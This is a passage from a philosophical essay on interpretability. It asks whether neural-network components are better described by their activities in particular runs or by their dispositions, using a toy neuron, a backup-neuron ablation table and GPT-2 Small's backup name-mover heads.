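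In a network, researchers can always obtain the details, because they have every weight. The curve neuron responds to curves because its weights combine the outputs of detectors for lines and early curves. *Curve Circuits* describes a copy of this arrangement made by hand. To avoid the charge of emptiness, researchers can replace "it added 3 because it is disposed to add 3" with the example neuron's calculation: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 2 = 1, and 3 × 1 = 3.

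However, the weights alone are not an explanation. Most readers also need an account of how the weights work together. Without one, a printout of the curve circuit's weights would help them no more than the label "curve detector" does.

A critic could also ask what the disposition adds to an explanation of the response by the weights. It makes the explanation more general. The rescaled neuron described earlier, with input weights of 6 and 3, always contributes the same amount as the example neuron. Two networks containing these neurons always give the same output because the neurons share a disposition, even though their weights differ.

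Defenders of activities can also reply that the calculation explains the result only because something multiplies and adds, which stored numbers don't do. On their view, describing the basis of a disposition therefore requires describing operations, which Machamer and colleagues would call activities. A defender of powers would answer that the chip has the power to multiply. Whether multiplying is fundamentally an activity or the exercise of a power makes no difference to any claim about a neuron, because interpretability researchers take multiplication and addition for granted.

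### Why this output, and what otherwise?

A third position is that explanations need both kinds of description because people ask two kinds of question. Some questions are about what happened, such as "Why did the output rise by 3?", and the answer has to include the actual input, (1, 1). Others, such as "What would the neuron add for (0, 4)?", may be about an input that never occurs, so the answer has to come from a rule.

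Some of the philosophers who emphasise activities accept part of this. Machamer and colleagues hold that an entity's properties determine which activities it can engage in, and that entities and activities are interdependent. The pluralism of Williams and colleagues suggests a similar view, since they think that controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception may call for different descriptions. But they are discussing rival ways of dividing a network, so applying their pluralism to activities and dispositions goes beyond what they say.

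Work on causation offers more direct support. In *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion*, Psillos (2003) identifies two leading approaches, one based on the difference a cause makes and the other on mechanisms. According to his subtitle, he aims to harmonise them. In their later paper, Psillos and Ioannidis describe a problem case for each. If a plant dies for lack of water, the lack of water made a difference, but no mechanism connects an absence to the death. If two causes independently produce the same effect, neither makes a difference, because the effect would have occurred without it.

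A small circuit with a backup neuron shows how the two questions can have different answers. A signal s is 1. The main neuron computes p = max(0, s) and adds 3p to the output. The backup neuron computes q = max(0, s − p) and adds 3q.

| Neurons ablated | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Main neuron | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Backup neuron | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact circuit, the output was 3 because the main neuron added 3, but it would also have been 3 without that neuron. Someone who knew only what happened in the intact circuit would expect the output to fall if the main neuron were removed, while someone who had only ablated the neurons one at a time would think that neither mattered.

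The case also tests the claim that all evidence for a mechanism is evidence of difference-making. The output is a sum, so a researcher can see from a single run, without ablating anything, that the main neuron contributed 3 and the backup 0. Psillos and Ioannidis could reply that these numbers are evidence about causes only because the researcher already knows how changing a term changes a sum. That seems right, but this knowledge is about addition in general, and the researcher still learns from the run that the main neuron, not the backup, made the contribution.

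The strongest objection to the two-questions view is that answering "Why this output?" already requires conditionals. Suppose the example neuron has a third input, x3, with a weight of 0. On (1, 1, 5), it multiplies 5 by 0 and adds the result to its sum. A record of the run includes this operation, but nothing in the record marks it as irrelevant. It is irrelevant because the output would have been 3 whatever the value of x3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Woodward's similar criticism that accounts based on activities do not explain why some factors are relevant and others are not. Ioannidis and Psillos go further, arguing that every mechanism depends on laws or counterfactuals.

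The objection shows that the two answers overlap, but they still require different information. To explain one output, a researcher needs the actual values and some conditionals about changing them. Predicting the network's behaviour elsewhere requires conditionals that cover a wide range of inputs, but not the values from any particular run. A researcher can have either kind of information without the other. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' adjusted model had the same activities as the original on a prompt but different dispositions, and the example neuron's formula does not explain any particular output by itself.

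Critics of counterfactual accounts also point out that it is hard to say what would make a counterfactual true. This is easier than usual when the counterfactual concerns a different input to a network, because anyone with the weights can run the network on that input. It is harder to say what would have happened "without this head", because the answer depends on the type of ablation, and the question is incomplete until someone specifies one.

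### The same equation in different words

The dispute may seem to be merely verbal, because both sides accept the same equations. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a paper on automating scientific discovery, comes close to combining the two descriptions in one definition. *From Observation to Insight* writes a mechanism as

m = (V, f)

where V stands for the entities and their properties, and f for the activities that change them. But a function gives a result for every state in its domain, including states that never occur. What the paper calls activities is therefore also a statement of dispositions. Barez and colleagues are similarly permissive. They use "mechanism" for an organisation of activations, of units that represent something, or of the transformations applied to them. Activations belong to a particular run, while a transformation can be a rule that stays the same between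 runs.

One can reconstruct the argument as follows. Everyone agrees that the example neuron computes a = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 2). Substituting (1, 1) for the variables gives an activity, and leaving the variables open gives a disposition. No experiment could support the equation under one description and refute it under the other, so the descriptions differ only in wording. Hochstein thinks disputes about mechanistic explanation arise partly because people fail to separate questions about mechanisms in the world, models of those mechanisms, and explanations. That may be happening here, with one side talking about the running neuron and the other about the formula that describes it.

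The problem with this argument is that the descriptions are not equivalent. Beckmann's two readings of a matrix product, by rows and by columns, contain the same information. But the neuron's formula does not include the fact that (1, 1) occurred, and the record of that run does not determine the formula, because it also fits a neuron with activation max(0, x1). A researcher can calculate the activity from the formula and the input, but has to infer the formula from activities, and that inference could be wrong. The equation provides both descriptions only to someone who already has it, and finding a usable equation is most of the work of describing components larger than a neuron.

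A narrower version of the wording view survives this objection. Researchers who write that a head "copies names" usually mean that it does so regularly and would do so on other text, not just that it did so in one run. Machamer and colleagues also understand activities this way. They think the regularities in a mechanism support counterfactuals, such as the claim that changing one base in a strand of DNA would produce a protein that binds more tightly. "Copies names", understood as a regularity, leads to the same predictions as "is disposed to copy names". The remaining question is whether activities or dispositions are more fundamental, and no ablation or patching experiment could help answer it.

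The choice between activities and dispositions is therefore a matter of wording when both sides are describing a component's regular behaviour, but not when one side has only a record of particular runs.

### A neuron and a backup head

The four views give the following descriptions of the example neuron and of a backup name mover in GPT-2 Small:

| View | The example neuron | A backup name mover |
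|---|---|---|
| Activities first | It added 3 on (1, 1) | It contributed little in the intact model and supplied the name in the damaged one |
| Dispositions first | It adds three times the excess of 2x1 + x2 over 2 | It would supply a name if it received the right signal from earlier heads |
| Both | It added 3 because the input was (1, 1), and it would add 6 for (0, 4) | It does little to explain the answer, but helps explain why the answer survives the loss of the name movers |
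| Wording only | One formula supports every description above | The head's weights and the vectors it receives support every description above |

For the neuron, the choice hardly affects anyone's work. The formula is short and easy to read, and it gives the activity for any input. Only someone who relied solely on the observed runs would be worse off, because they could not say what the neuron would do on (0, 4).

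The backup head is a harder case for every view. If we describe components primarily by their activities, the head has one role in the intact model and another in the damaged one, although its weights are the same in both. A defender of this view can accept that, but the word "backup", like "understudy", describes a readiness to take over, which is a disposition. The label would make no sense if it referred only to what the head does in the intact model.

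Putting dispositions first gives the head the same role in both models, provided that someone can state the stimulus condition. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the name movers normally remove the signal to which the backups respond. This would supply the condition, but the evidence for it is preliminary. If the suggestion is wrong, the head may still have a stable disposition with a different trigger.

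Someone who accepts both descriptions can say that the name movers produce the answer "Mary" and that the backups help preserve it if the name movers are removed. An engineer who wants to correct a mistaken name needs both facts, because disabling the heads that produced it might leave the mistake in place.

The wording view is weaker here than it was for the neuron. "This head moves names" and "this head would move names if the name movers were gone" lead to different predictions about the intact model, and for this task only the second is accurate. Researchers also have not yet agreed on a short formula for what the backup head is disposed to do. They are still unsure about this despite having its every weight, unlike with aspirin, whose effects people knew long before anyone knew how it worked.
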